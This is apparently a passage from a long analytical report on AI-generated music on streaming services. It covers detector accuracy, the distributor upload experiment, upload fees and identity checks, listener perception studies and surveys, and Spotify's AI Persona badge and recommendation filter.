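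### Songs that are partly generated

Deezer and Tidal aim their rules at wholly generated recordings, but Deezer's detector can't reliably tell these from partly generated ones. It measures how strong the traces of AI generation are, and Moussallam said in the TechRadar interview that the company "can't really say" that it detects only fully generated songs. Deezer's upload figures, which describe the tracks as fully generated, may therefore include some that are only partly generated.

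Rigaud and colleagues at Deezer tested a detector, trained only on wholly human and wholly generated music, on songs that mixed the two. They took 150 songs with separate recordings of the vocals and the accompaniment, and passed one or the other through a decoder to imitate a generated part. With both parts at their original levels, the detector marked 98.7% of the songs with a generated accompaniment as generated, but only 55.3% of those with generated vocals. When the researchers made the generated voice much quieter, the second figure fell to 12%.

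The accompaniment matters more because drums and cymbals dominate the high frequencies that the detector analyzes. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) reports clear traces in generated drums and guitars, very faint ones in vocals and practically none in bass. A singer who uses a generated backing track could therefore lose her royalties on Tidal as if the whole song were generated. Somebody who puts a cloned voice over a real band has a fair chance of avoiding detection, though most listeners would probably consider that the worse deception.

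Separating a song into vocals and accompaniment before running the detector doesn't reliably show which part was generated. The separation software spreads the traces of generation across both parts, and the detector marked 94.7% of real vocals as generated when the accompaniment was generated. Rigaud and colleagues got better results by comparing the strength of the traces with the loudness of each part over time. If the traces vanish whenever the singer pauses, the voice is probably the generated part. Their system still often confused a real singer over a generated backing with a wholly generated song, and they tested it on imitations made with a single decoder, not on songs from Suno.

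Liu and colleagues tested another kind of mixture, human recordings that an AI model had remixed. Deezer's method missed 36.8% of them. ResNet18+Spec caught them all, but it was also one of the detectors that wrongly flagged over 40% of the old human recordings, so a service that used it to catch remixes would falsely accuse far too many musicians.

### New generators and watermarks

Detectors also have to keep up with new generators. In Afchar and colleagues' experiments, a detector trained on one family of decoders recognised almost nothing from another. The Fourier paper's detector caught nearly every song from two older versions of Suno that it hadn't seen in training, but only 39.8% from an unfamiliar version of Udio, which the researchers suspect has a different design. This fits the theory that versions with the same decoder design should leave the same peaks.

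A detector that finds no familiar traces normally treats a song as human-made, so a new generator mostly causes it to miss AI-generated songs, which is less harmful to human musicians than a false flag. Afchar and colleagues found that further training on a new decoder restored high accuracy, and compared the work to updating antivirus software. Until someone notices the new generator and collects examples, its users can upload freely.

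Altered files can defeat detectors too, though retraining on altered examples restores much of the accuracy.

In *MusicDET*, Han, Wang and Gui (2026) try to avoid the constant updates by training a detector only on human music. It learns what human recordings normally look like and flags recordings that seem improbable. It did better than conventional detectors on songs from unfamiliar generators. But an unusual human recording may also look improbable, so experimental musicians would be wrongly flagged most often. Deezer said in 2025 that it had made significant progress on detecting music from generators without examples from them, but didn't give figures.

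Reading the watermarks that Suno and Udio already put in their songs would be more direct than searching for traces the generators leave by accident. Distributors could recognise most generated songs at upload if Suno gave them a tool to read its watermarks.

Watermarking depends on cooperation from the companies that sell song generators, which have little reason to help others reject their customers' songs. People who run open-source generators at home could leave the watermark out. Afchar and colleagues think watermarks could stop most ordinary users from passing off generated songs as human-made, but call the technique "far from flawless". A watermark also wouldn't settle what to do with a song that contains one generated guitar part.

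### Eighty-eight songs, eleven distributors

In November and December 2025, Wu and colleagues tested whether distributors would stop generated music. They made songs with Suno, Udio and two open-source generators, along with AI-made lyrics and cover art, and sent eight songs to each of 11 distributors under invented artist names. Five of the distributors prohibited generated music at the time.

| Distributor | Price | Share of royalties kept | Allowed generated music | Songs approved | Songs marked as AI |
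|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD Baby | $9.99 a track | 9% | No | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Horus Music | $23.03 a year | 0% | No | 1 of 8 | 0 |
| Offstep | $18.00 a year | 0% | No | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Soundrop | $4.99 a track | 15% | No | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| TuneCore | $22.99 a year | 0% | No | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Amuse | $23.99 a year | 0% | Yes | 8 of 8 | 4 |
| DistroKid | $24.99 a year | 0% | Yes | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Ditto | $19.00 a year | 0% | Yes | 8 of 8 | 0 |
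| Landr | $23.99 a year | 0% | Yes | 8 of 8 | 6 |
| RouteNote | Free | 15% | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| UnitedMasters | $19.99 a year | 0% | Yes | 8 of 8 | 0 |

The distributors approved 73 of the 88 songs. Four of the five that prohibited generated music approved all eight they received. CD Baby and Offstep say that people review every submission, but their reviewers either didn't notice or didn't object. Only Amuse and Landr marked any of the songs as AI, and both allowed AI music. Ditto marked none, though it uses SubmitHub, the same commercial detector as Amuse.

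Horus and RouteNote rejected the other 15 songs, saying only that they didn't meet company requirements. Wu and colleagues conclude that the reasons had nothing to do with AI. That is likely for RouteNote, which allowed generated music, but Horus prohibited it and may have suspected, without saying so, that the songs were generated.

Spotify and Tidal accepted all 73 songs that distributors had approved, and Apple Music rejected only two. The researchers later removed the songs, which had received only a handful of plays.

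Eight songs per distributor are enough to show that a ban wasn't working, but not to rank the companies. The researchers also left out distributors that require proof of identity, which may be stricter in other ways. The results describe late 2025. Since then, CD Baby and Horus have decided to allow AI music, while TuneCore has tightened its checks. Within about five months, TuneCore went from approving eight generated songs to questioning Zao, a real metalcore band. If the experiment were repeated, TuneCore would probably approve fewer generated songs, but it would also question more real musicians.

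### Charges, caps and identity checks

Because detection will remain imperfect, Wu and colleagues also suggest making mass uploads more expensive or difficult, which doesn't require knowing whether AI made a song. The table compares someone who uploads 6,000 songs a year, about as many as a $100 Suno subscription allows, with a musician who releases 12. The prices and limits are invented, but close to what distributors charge now.

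| Rule | Yearly cost for 6,000 songs | Yearly cost for 12 songs |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Flat fee of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| $5 per track | $30,000 | $60 |
| $25 for the first 20 tracks, then $5 each | $29,925 | $25 |
| $25 per account, at most 30 tracks a month | $425, using 17 accounts | $25 |
| $5 per album or single | $300, using albums of 100 tracks | $5 for one album, $60 for 12 singles |

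A higher flat fee would be the worst choice for musicians. Doubling it would add less than half a cent per song for the mass uploader, but $25 for someone who releases one single a year.

A charge per track works much better. At the 0.28 cents a play that the Chicago estimates imply, a song needs almost 1,800 plays to earn back a $5 charge, and few generated songs get that many. Most human songs don't either, so many amateurs would lose money. Their losses would be modest, though. Active human artists have released an average of 13 tracks since the start of 2024, which would cost $65 at $5 each, compared with $50 for two years of a $25 annual subscription.

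A fee charged only for high volumes would spare ordinary musicians. But it would also fall on people with honest reasons to upload a lot, such as a small label with many artists on one account, or a composer of background music who records several pieces a week. A distributor could exempt them after checking who they are, though this would take some paperwork.

Under a per-album charge, mass uploaders would save money by packing hundreds of songs into each album, and Wu and colleagues point out that such albums would be easy to spot. But the charge would also penalise musicians who prefer to release one song at a time.

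A cap is gentler on musicians but easier to get around. Few human musicians would reach a limit of 30 tracks a month, though a band uploading its back catalogue might have to spread it over several months. A mass uploader can open more accounts, which in the example raises the cost of distribution to only seven cents a song.

Any distributor that introduces these charges on its own will also lose customers to one that doesn't. CD Baby and Soundrop already charged per track during the experiment, but people could still upload through DistroKid. Wu and colleagues think streaming services could put pressure on distributors, because they deal with fairly few of them and can see what each one charges.

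Identity checks would make caps harder to evade, since one person can't easily pass them as 17 different people. Only three of the 18 distributors on the researchers' initial list require them. Wu and colleagues found many mass uploaders on Reddit who said they avoid those companies for fear of copyright claims or legal trouble. Checks could also discourage people from putting songs on a stranger's profile, as happened to Ormella. They wouldn't stop someone willing to upload 6,000 songs under their own name, and determined fraudsters can borrow or buy an identity.

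For most musicians, an identity check would take a few minutes with a passport and might delay their first release. It would be harder on those who lack suitable documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a singer whose songs criticise her government. A distributor can release her music under a pseudonym, but she would have to trust the company not to reveal her legal name.

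## Whether listeners can tell, and what they want

Deezer's software recognises an unaltered Suno song almost every time, but most people can't. In several experiments their guesses were close to chance, and some listeners liked a generated song less only after learning that it was generated. In surveys, large majorities want generated songs labelled. Support for a filter to hide them is less consistent, and there is little sign that listeners want streaming services to remove them.

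### Telling generated songs from human ones

The best-known test comes from Deezer, which paid the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries in October 2025. Participants heard three tracks and had to decide whether they were fully AI-generated. Wendel reports that 97% "failed". All three tracks were rock, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Two were generated, and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

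Wendel doesn't define failure. If participants had to be right about all three tracks, 12.5% would have passed by tossing a coin, but only 3% did. Participants probably assumed that most music is human-made. Someone who answers "human" four times out of five, whatever is playing, has a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2% chance of getting all three right. The test therefore suggests that people take generated rock for human music by default. It doesn't show that 97% of people can't hear any difference, especially as it used only three songs.

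*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a more careful experiment at a Brazilian university. The researchers paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit with songs from Jamendo, a site for independent musicians. Each of the 308 listeners heard two random pairs and two pairs of similar-sounding songs in the same genre. For each pair, listeners could label the first song, the second, both or neither as AI-generated, or say they couldn't tell.

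With random pairs, listeners who picked one song were right 53% of the time, which is no better than chance. With similar pairs they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs had lyrics. A likely explanation is that a metal song and a pop song differ in so many ways that the signs of AI are hard to notice. When the songs are alike, a robotic voice or odd pronunciation stands out more. Listeners who answered correctly commented more often on the vocals, the sound and technical quality.

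These percentages leave out everyone who answered "both", "neither" or "can't tell". When those answers are included, only 34% were correct. The advantage of similar pairs is also less certain than it looks, because there were only ten of them. When the researchers allowed for some pairs being easier than others, the evidence for it became weak (p = 0.10).

People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music. Older listeners did worse. On Spotify, people hear songs one at a time and nobody tells them that one may be generated, so they probably notice even less than the participants did with random pairs.

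Results also depend on the generator. Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, asked more than 2,500 people which of two ten-second instrumental clips they preferred, without saying where the clips came from. Two versions of Suno and one of Udio, all from 2024, beat the human-made tracks from Jamendo. The researchers gave each generator a strength score, from which the chance that people prefer a clip from generator A to one from generator B follows:

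eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a and b are the two scores. Suno's version 3.5 scored 1.184 and version 3 scored 0.958, so people would choose the newer version about 56% of the time. They would choose version 3.5 over the weakest generator, which scored −1.366, about 93% of the time. Researchers who used the weakest generator in an experiment could easily conclude that people dislike the sound of AI music.

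Better generators also sound more human. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025), listeners rated clips from 1 (definitely AI) to 6 (definitely human). Clips from Suno 3.5 averaged 3.64, while clips from Stable Audio, a rival generator, averaged 2.88. The newest songs in the Brazilian experiment were from February 2025, before Suno released versions 4.5 and 5, so listeners would probably find today's songs harder to identify.

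Musical training doesn't always help listeners identify AI music. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 18 melodies to 71 musically trained people and asked whether a person, an AI or both together had composed each one. The listeners correctly identified 45% of the human melodies, compared with 33% by chance, and were close to chance on the others. But the AI generator was small and trained on one composer's work, and the melodies had none of the singing that let listeners in Brazil recognize Suno's music.

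### The same song with and without a label

If people rate the same recording lower when it is labelled as AI, they are reacting to its stated source rather than its sound. Stammer and colleagues tested this by playing AI-generated clips to 178 people. They told one group that the clips were AI-generated and another that they came from film soundtracks. Average liking on a five-point scale was 2.88 in the first group and 3.18 in the second.

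A third group, told to expect a mix of human and AI music and to guess which was which, gave an average of 2.87. Suspicion may therefore lower ratings as much as a label does. The word "soundtrack" may instead have raised ratings by making people think of films. In a stricter analysis that allowed for differences between participants, including their general attitude to AI, the gap between the two labels shrank to 0.21 and could have been due to chance. The generator mattered more, since people rated Suno's clips 0.59 higher than Stable Audio's.

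A label can also change how people experience the music. In *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, the psychologists Wu and Holmes (2026) played piano pieces to 300 Americans and asked whether they had imagined a story while listening. Listeners imagined stories for 57% of the pieces labelled "Human" and 50% of those labelled "AI", regardless of the actual composer. The effect is modest, and it may not apply to pop songs because the pieces were classical in style.

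For Spotify, it matters more whether people would replay a song or pay for it. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They’re Told It’s AI*, describe a 2024 experiment with pop and electronic dance songs. Without labels, listeners were more inclined to replay the generated songs than the human-made ones. Learning that a song was generated made listeners less inclined to replay it and less willing to pay for it, mainly among pop listeners. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, which used only electronic dance music, the label made no difference.

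Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe of the University of Dayton found that an AI label can change what people do with a song without reducing their enjoyment of it. According to the university's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026), 88% of people said they preferred human-made music in the abstract. After listening for up to a minute, they rated the same generated song as highly under an AI label as under a human one, but they were 15–25% less willing to endorse AI music. The paper, *Liking Without Endorsing*, specifically mentions replaying and sharing songs. Poe's explanation is that people "just don't want to be seen liking it". That fits sharing better than replaying, which people can do in private.

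Not every experiment finds a penalty. *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias* (Hedrih, 2025) reports a study in Singapore in which people felt more happiness, interest and awe when generated pop songs were labelled as AI than when they were labelled as human-composed. Genre may explain some of the disagreement. Stammer and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI label hurt classical music but not electronic music, which people already expect to sound artificial. But their own experiment, which covered 15 styles, found no such difference.

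On balance, an AI label seems to put some people off, particularly pop listeners, though the size of the effect varies a lot. That strengthens the case for labelling, because listeners evidently care whether music is AI-generated even though they can't reliably hear it. It also means that a label puts musicians who use AI openly at a disadvantage, even if their songs are good.

### What people say they want

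Luminate, an entertainment data company, asks Americans whether knowing that generative AI had helped to produce music would make them more or less interested in it. *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (Schomer, 2026) reports that the "more interested" share minus the "less interested" share fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% that November. The difference was already −20% in September, when 44% were less interested and 24% more interested, according to Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026). The fall therefore seems to have happened over the summer, when the Velvet Sundown was in the news.

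Among the youngest listeners, Generations Alpha and Z, net interest fell 10 points, from −6% to −16%. Each survey included fewer than 500 of them, so the margin of error on that change is also about 10 points. A separate question about how comfortable people are with AI in the music they hear provides better evidence. Young listeners' net comfort fell by 14 to 21 points for all five uses of AI in the survey, most of all for songs in the style of a real artist. Older people remain the most negative.

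Even so, not all listeners reject AI music. When asked about a new song performed by an AI voice, 49% of American music listeners were uncomfortable, 27% were indifferent and 24% were comfortable. The Morgan Stanley survey cited in *Majority of Gen Z and millennials are listening to AI music* (Marshall, 2026) doesn't necessarily contradict Luminate's findings about young people, because someone can listen to AI music and still be less interested in it than before.

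Listeners agree much more about labels. In both of Deezer's surveys, 80% of respondents wanted them, and in 2026 Wendel reported that this included labels for songs made only partly with AI. Deezer's own tags are meant only for fully generated music. Deezer sells detection software, so it has an interest in the result.

Other surveys also found that most people want AI-generated music labeled. Three Nordic societies that collect royalties for songwriters paid for a YouGov survey of 4,033 people. Interspace Music's *Nordic Digital Music Survey 2026* reports that 77% wanted labels, up from 58% in 2024. Those societies also have a stake in the debate, but NL Times' *Majority in Netherlands want labels for AI-generated music* (2026) reports majority support in a Dutch survey too. Labels are easy to support because they require nothing from listeners, but the sponsors' interests alone can't easily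 explain such broad and consistent support.

In the Nordic survey, 74% wanted the option to filter AI-generated music out of recommendations and playlists. In Deezer's 2025 survey, only 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter it out. The surveys covered different countries, but their wording may also explain the gap, since people may want a filter without planning to use it. Both results support offering a filter, but neither shows that most people want AI-generated music hidden by default.

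Deezer also asked about payouts in 2025, and 69% of respondents thought fully AI-generated music should earn less than human-made music. Lower payouts would be stricter than Deezer's own policy but milder than Tidal's refusal to pay anything.

Deezer's 2025 survey suggests that many listeners wouldn't want generated songs removed altogether, though the published results don't include a question about this. In the survey, 66% of streaming users said they would listen to a fully generated song at least once out of curiosity, while 40% said they would skip one without listening. At least 6% must have given both answers, since people answer hypothetical questions loosely. A filter would let listeners skip generated songs while keeping them available to those who are curious.

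### What people play

Some AI acts have large audiences despite these attitudes. By late February 2026, according to Schomer, Xania Monet, the singer invented by Telisha Jones, had 117 million plays in the United States, and Breaking Rust, a country act, had 71 million. The 14 AI acts on Luminate's list together had about 522 million audio and video plays. Luminate compares their audiences to those of typical emerging artists.

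For most AI acts, play counts can't show that people who say they dislike AI music play it anyway, because many listeners didn't know what they were hearing. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 58% of streaming users believed that their service had never recommended a fully generated song to them, and another 25% weren't sure. When listeners don't know that a song is AI-generated, playing it is some evidence that they like the sound, but not that they accept the use of AI.

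*Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) puts generated music at less than 0.5% of listening. If listeners can't tell which songs are generated, they can't avoid them for that reason, so the low share wouldn't prove that people reject generated music, as critics could claim.

Monet is a better test because her use of AI was widely reported. Most of her 117 million plays came after Billboard covered her record deal in September 2025. Some people must have known and listened anyway, because they liked the songs or were curious. Nobody can say how many, since many listeners don't read the music press and some plays may have come from bots.

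A streaming service could settle much of this by showing an AI label to a random half of its users and comparing how often each half skips, saves and replays the same songs. That would measure what people do during ordinary listening, which surveys and laboratory experiments don't. It would also show whether people who say they want labels take any notice of them.

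## Whether the badge and the filters answer the complaint

Most listeners in the surveys want labels on generated songs, but Spotify's badge instead marks profiles that show invented people. The badge answers the complaint that started the dispute, because it covers profiles like the Velvet Sundown's, which had pictures of four men who didn't exist. It doesn't cover generated songs on profiles without a lifelike AI-made face. For those, Spotify relies on its recommendation filter, and nobody outside the company can see which songs the filter catches.

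### Four profiles and one definition

Under Spotify's rules, the badge is for artists who present themselves through an AI-made, lifelike human. By November, the company's help page also listed some exemptions. According to Hypebot's guide for musicians, *Spotify AI Persona Badge* (2026), the badge isn't meant for people who merely use AI tools, if their profile represents a real person, a stage name or a non-photorealistic character. The table applies these rules to four kinds of profile, and the last column shows whether each could get the Verified by Spotify check mark.

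| Profile | AI Persona badge | Recommended by default | Check mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real person who releases wholly generated songs | No | Yes, unless the filter treats the songs as slop or spam | No, if the profile is mainly AI-generated music |
| Cartoon avatar with generated songs | No | Yes, on the same condition | No, for the same reason |
| Human recording under an AI-made, lifelike face | Yes | No, except to followers and others who seek the artist out | No |
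| Session musician with many pseudonyms and no AI-made faces | No | Yes | Possible, but only with signs of a real career under that name |

The human recording gets the badge, but two profiles full of generated songs do not. These are awkward cases, though, and many of the best-known AI acts have both a synthetic face and synthetic music. *Spotify to start tagging AI artists on the platform*, an article on the Irish music site Nialler9, predicts that the badge will apply to Xania Monet. The badge should also apply to Sienna Rose, an AI-generated singer who had three songs on Spotify's Viral 50 playlist for the United States earlier in 2026.

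The cartoon exemption makes the badge easy to avoid. Someone behind an AI-generated singer can replace her portrait with a drawing or a sunset and keep releasing the same songs. Spotify may review a profile again when its picture changes, but under the published definition the new version wouldn't qualify for a badge. A stock photograph of a real model might also work because it isn't AI-generated, though it would deceive listeners as much as an AI-made face.

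A human musician who uses an AI-made face loses recommendations for a choice unrelated to the recording. She may have a good reason, such as wanting to stay anonymous, and she could keep her recommendations by using a drawing instead. It's less clear what happens if she uses AI to make a flattering portrait of herself. Spotify is looking for people who don't exist, so she ought to be exempt. But mistakes seem most likely in cases like hers, because a reviewer who has never seen her can't easily tell that the portrait shows a real person.

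Spotify looks for AI-made imagery when it assigns the badge, so a session musician can use hundreds of invented names and biographies without getting one. The badge therefore doesn't cover Johan Röhr's 650 aliases or Ekfat, the supposed Icelandic beatmaker who was really three Swedes. MPR News' *Spotify is accused of creating fake artists* (2017) described such playlist music as credited to phantoms, and reported that a listener liked a song by one of them, Charlie Key, enough to record her own version. It also pointed out that real artists such as Daft Punk have avoided publicity. Spotify can reasonably say that pseudonyms are an old custom, but listeners can't learn from the badge whether the person on a profile exists if the persona was invented without AI.

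### The profile or the track

Nialler9 objects that Spotify examines the artist's picture while other services examine the music. Its example is "Rubberz", a synth-pop song that the rapper Fenix Flexin released in June 2026. Listeners noticed that the British-accented vocal sounded nothing like him. He denied for two months that it was AI, and once told a commenter that he had only added Auto-Tune, reverb and a fake accent.

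The producer Medasin then traced the song to Treblo, a song generator, and Treblo's co-founder said it had been made with Treblo. On 7 August the rapper wrote that he "never said I didn't use AI", but that AI had nothing to do with the recording process. By then the song had reached a major US chart.

Fenix Flexin is a real person with a ten-year career, so he wouldn't get the badge. Nialler9 is probably right that he could more plausibly get the check mark. Spotify allows verification for artists who use AI tools responsibly and "present themselves authentically", and one disputed song doesn't make a whole catalogue AI-generated. The voluntary AI Credits wouldn't have helped either, because he would have had to declare the AI use he was denying in interviews.

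"Rubberz" is a weaker argument for labelling tracks than it first appears. A producer, several journalists and the company behind the generator all looked into the song, and the artist still disputes what AI contributed. Treblo's own detector flagged it, but detectors made by others often miss songs from generators they weren't trained on. Spotify would have taken a real risk by labelling the song in June.

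Nialler9 argues more convincingly that the uploads diluting the royalty pool are mostly ambient, lo-fi and sleep tracks with abstract covers and no persona. "Mostly" is a guess, because nobody has published figures on how many generated profiles have a lifelike face. But it's a sensible guess, since people who put on a sleep playlist rarely look at the artist's picture, and an uploader with 300 profiles has little reason to make a convincing face for each.

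Spotify still replies that AI use in songs is a matter of degree, while a profile either represents a human or doesn't. In October it added a practical reason, conceding in a statement quoted by Stereogum that AI detection "has limitations, and it will only get harder as generative AI evolves". Those limitations don't explain why Spotify couldn't put a "likely" label on songs that several detectors agree are wholly generated, since it was willing to badge profiles on the basis of an "informed determination".

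Some of Nialler9's comparisons are too favourable to Spotify's rivals. The article says Deezer demonetises AI music completely, but Deezer withholds royalties only for fraudulent plays. It is right, however, that the August announcement didn't mention royalties, and the badge did nothing for people who complain about the royalty pool.

Listeners may also misread the badge. Spotify says a badged artist's music may be fully human-made, fully generated or a mix, but few people will read a help page before deciding what "AI" next to a name means. An AI label makes some listeners less willing to replay a song, so a composer with an AI-made portrait could lose plays because people wrongly assume a machine wrote the music. Other listeners may take the absence of a badge as proof that a person made the music.

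### The roll-out since September

Badges began to appear in mid-September, as promised. By 20 October Spotify had put them on thousands of profiles, and it called itself "currently the only major streaming service" to label AI-generated artist identities, according to Hypebot. If that is true, it is partly because Deezer and others chose to label the songs instead.

In August Spotify said that listeners would see the badge on playlist tracks from mid-September, but in early October its help page for listeners still described this as "coming soon". The badge would be most useful in playlists, since many people never open an artist's profile. By mid-November Hypebot listed playlist tracks and the screen for the song now playing among the places where the badge appears, but added that some listeners might not see it yet.

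The Chicago researchers had found 266,000 artists who released only generated songs. Even if "thousands" meant 9,999 badges, they would cover less than 4% of those artists. The reviewers didn't necessarily miss the rest, because many have no lifelike face and most have too few listeners to reach Spotify's threshold for review. If a few thousand acts get most of the plays, badging those acts could inform most of the people who hear generated music under a false face.

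Nialler9 criticises the threshold because new AI acts start out small. That matters more for fraud than for deception, since a fraudster can spread bot plays over hundreds of small profiles so that none stands out, though a badge wouldn't stop bot plays whatever the threshold.

The check mark doesn't fill the gap, because about 98% of artists have neither mark. Spotify had verified 300,000 artists by October, while the Chicago count found about 13.7 million in the catalogue. Spotify can answer that the verified ones make up over 99% of the artists people actively search for, but listeners don't need much help with those. They are more likely to wonder about an unfamiliar artist whose song came up after a playlist ended, and that artist will often have neither mark.

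Spotify hasn't published how many of the badges are self-declared and how many are "Likely AI Persona". That split would show whether artists are as willing to disclose as the company hoped. Hypebot advises artists to declare because being open looks better than being caught. Spotify has made a mistaken declaration easier to undo. In August an artist had to contact the company, but the newer help page lists steps for removing it on the web.

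There are also no figures for how many musicians appealed, how many succeeded or how long appeals took. No report on the October update describes a real musician whom Spotify wrongly badged. That is mildly encouraging, because musicians in disputes with TuneCore and DistroKid complained loudly and reporters covered their complaints. But the badge had been visible for only about five weeks, and a little-known musician may not have noticed being badged.

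Tubefilter described listeners as the last line of defence when neither the artist nor Spotify has marked a profile. In August, the tool for reporting suspected personas was due "in the coming months", but reports on the October update don't mention it, so it's unclear whether listeners can use it yet. Until they can, people who spot a fake have to keep posting about it or send it to a volunteer database.

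### Fifty million tracks left out of recommendations

In the October update, Spotify also said it had kept more than 50 million slop and spam tracks out of recommendations, and its editors apply the same standard to their playlists, according to Paul. Because the filter applies to songs, it can catch generated ones that the badge misses, such as those released under a cartoon or a real name.

In the statement that Stereogum quotes, Spotify says it combines outside AI detectors with its other evidence because "no single signal catches slop or spam on its own". It also looks for networks of spammy playlists. This matters because the Velvet Sundown got part of its audience from other people's playlists, and the badge doesn't remove an act from playlists.

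Using detectors is a bigger change than Spotify suggested. In January the company said it didn't promote or penalise tracks made with AI tools. Suppose two songs have the same upload pattern and skip rate, and a detector flags one of them. If Spotify gives the detector's result any weight, the flagged song is more likely to disappear from recommendations. Spotify can argue that it penalises slop and treats AI use only as a sign of it, but an honest songwriter who uses Suno could still lose listeners because of the tool.

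Most of the fifty million filtered tracks probably had few listeners to lose, so recommendations may have changed less than the number suggests, even though it is about a fifth of the 256 million tracks in the leaked 2025 catalogue. The Chicago researchers' map of Spotify's recommendations, made in November 2025, contained only 33 million songs. Even if Spotify had since filtered out all of them, at least 17 million of the filtered tracks were not on the map, either because they were newer or because its chains of recommendations didn't lead to them.

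The 50 million filtered tracks can't all be generated music either, if Deezer's daily figures are a fair guide. The researchers found about 9.5 million generated tracks on Spotify in late 2025. If Spotify has received as many as Deezer since then, the total by October would be roughly 35 million. That would leave at least 15 million filtered tracks that people made or that were duplicates or other junk. That number could be much smaller, because Deezer's running total is higher than its daily figures imply.

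Reports disagree on what period the figure of 50 million excluded tracks covers. EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) assigned it to 2026, while McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop*, wrote that it covered the last year.

### Seventy-five million, once or twice

Sam Duboff said in July that Spotify tags slop and spam and stops recommending them, but removes tracks from the service only for "egregious spam", as Tubefilter reported. So the 50 million and the 75 million refer to different penalties. Adding them together could count some tracks twice, because Spotify may have filtered them first and deleted them later.

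The larger figure dates from September 2025, when Spotify announced that it had removed "over 75 million spammy tracks" in the previous 12 months, according to Music Business Worldwide. In July 2026, Duboff cited what was almost certainly the same count, which Tubefilter paraphrased as covering "a 12-month period". TechSpot called the tracks AI-generated and dated them to "2025 alone", though the 12 months had begun in the autumn of 2024.

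The figure appeared again in October 2026, when Spotify said it had removed more than 75 million tracks for "serious or repeated violations of our rules". EconoTimes noted that the company didn't say over what period it had removed them. Houghton dated the deletions to "earlier this year", which would make them a second batch.

Spotify most likely reused the old figure. The 75 million could be a new count, since, as River noted, the update reviewed the first year of the policies from September 2025, and a company reviewing a year would naturally count that year's deletions. But if Spotify had deleted another 75 million, its two-year total would be over 150 million, and it would have had every reason to say so. A running total is also unlikely, because it would mean Spotify had deleted very little since September 2025 while uploads kept growing. Only Spotify can settle the question, and until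 it does, 75 million is the most that anyone should treat as established.

The change from "spam tracks" to "AI tracks" began with Spotify's own presentation. Spotify released the figure in an announcement about AI, and in the same sentence called the 12 months "a period marked by the explosion of generative AI tools". It also wrote in its policy post that AI made mass uploads, duplicates and "other forms of slop" easier. These statements could all be true even if most of the tracks were duplicates of human recordings. Headline writers naturally concluded that the tracks were AI-generated, and the word "slop" made this seem safe because many people use it to mean AI content.

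By August, the mistake was in the title of Hypebot's *Good News! Spotify Removed 75 Million AI-Generated Slop Music Tracks* (2026). In October, the headline on Paul's article for Rolling Stone UK put "AI-generated slop or spam" in quotation marks, though the article quotes Spotify as saying only "slop or spam". The error makes Spotify look better, because it suggests that the company has deleted far more generated music than anyone can show. It also helps critics who want the amount of generated music to look as large as possible, so neither side has had much reason to correct it.

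### Engadget's complaint, and what outsiders can't check

Holt complains in Engadget that the filtered tracks aren't necessarily gone, which is fair as far as royalties are concerned. A track that stays in the catalogue can still earn them through search and other people's playlists. Fraudsters can also use bots to play it, which hardly requires recommendations and earns royalties if Spotify fails to catch the bots.

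Deleting all 50 million tracks would be a mistake, though. Spotify chose them partly because listeners skipped or ignored them, and listeners also skip plenty of legitimate music. If the filter were wrong about one track in 1,000, deletion would remove 50,000 recordings that didn't deserve it. If those recordings stay in the catalogue, people who know about them can still find them. Withholding royalties from tracks with fraudulent plays would be a better response to Engadget's complaint, and Spotify says it already acts against artificial streaming.

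Filtering has its own disadvantage, which is that musicians may not know when it affects them. A musician with a "Likely AI Persona" badge gets a notification and can appeal, but reports on the October update describe no such notice or appeal for a filtered track. Its maker might see only that fewer strangers are finding the song, which happens to most songs even without filtering.

Spotify hasn't named the detectors it uses, said how much weight it gives them or published a sample of the filtered tracks. Without a sample, outsiders can't tell how many of the tracks are AI-generated, how many were filtered by mistake or how often Spotify had recommended them before. The volunteer trackers that 404 Media described can estimate whether a song is AI-generated, but they can't see whether Spotify has filtered it.

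The badge is much easier to check than the filter because everybody can see it. A researcher could take the 1,000 most popular acts in a volunteer database, pick out those with lifelike AI-made faces and count how many have a badge. A sample of human musicians with glossy portraits would help show how often Spotify makes mistakes. To test the filter, the Chicago team could repeat its simulated listening sessions. If the share of sessions with a generated song has fallen well below the earlier 4.4% while generated uploads kept arriving, listeners are getting some of what they asked for, whatever the 50 million tracks turn out to be.
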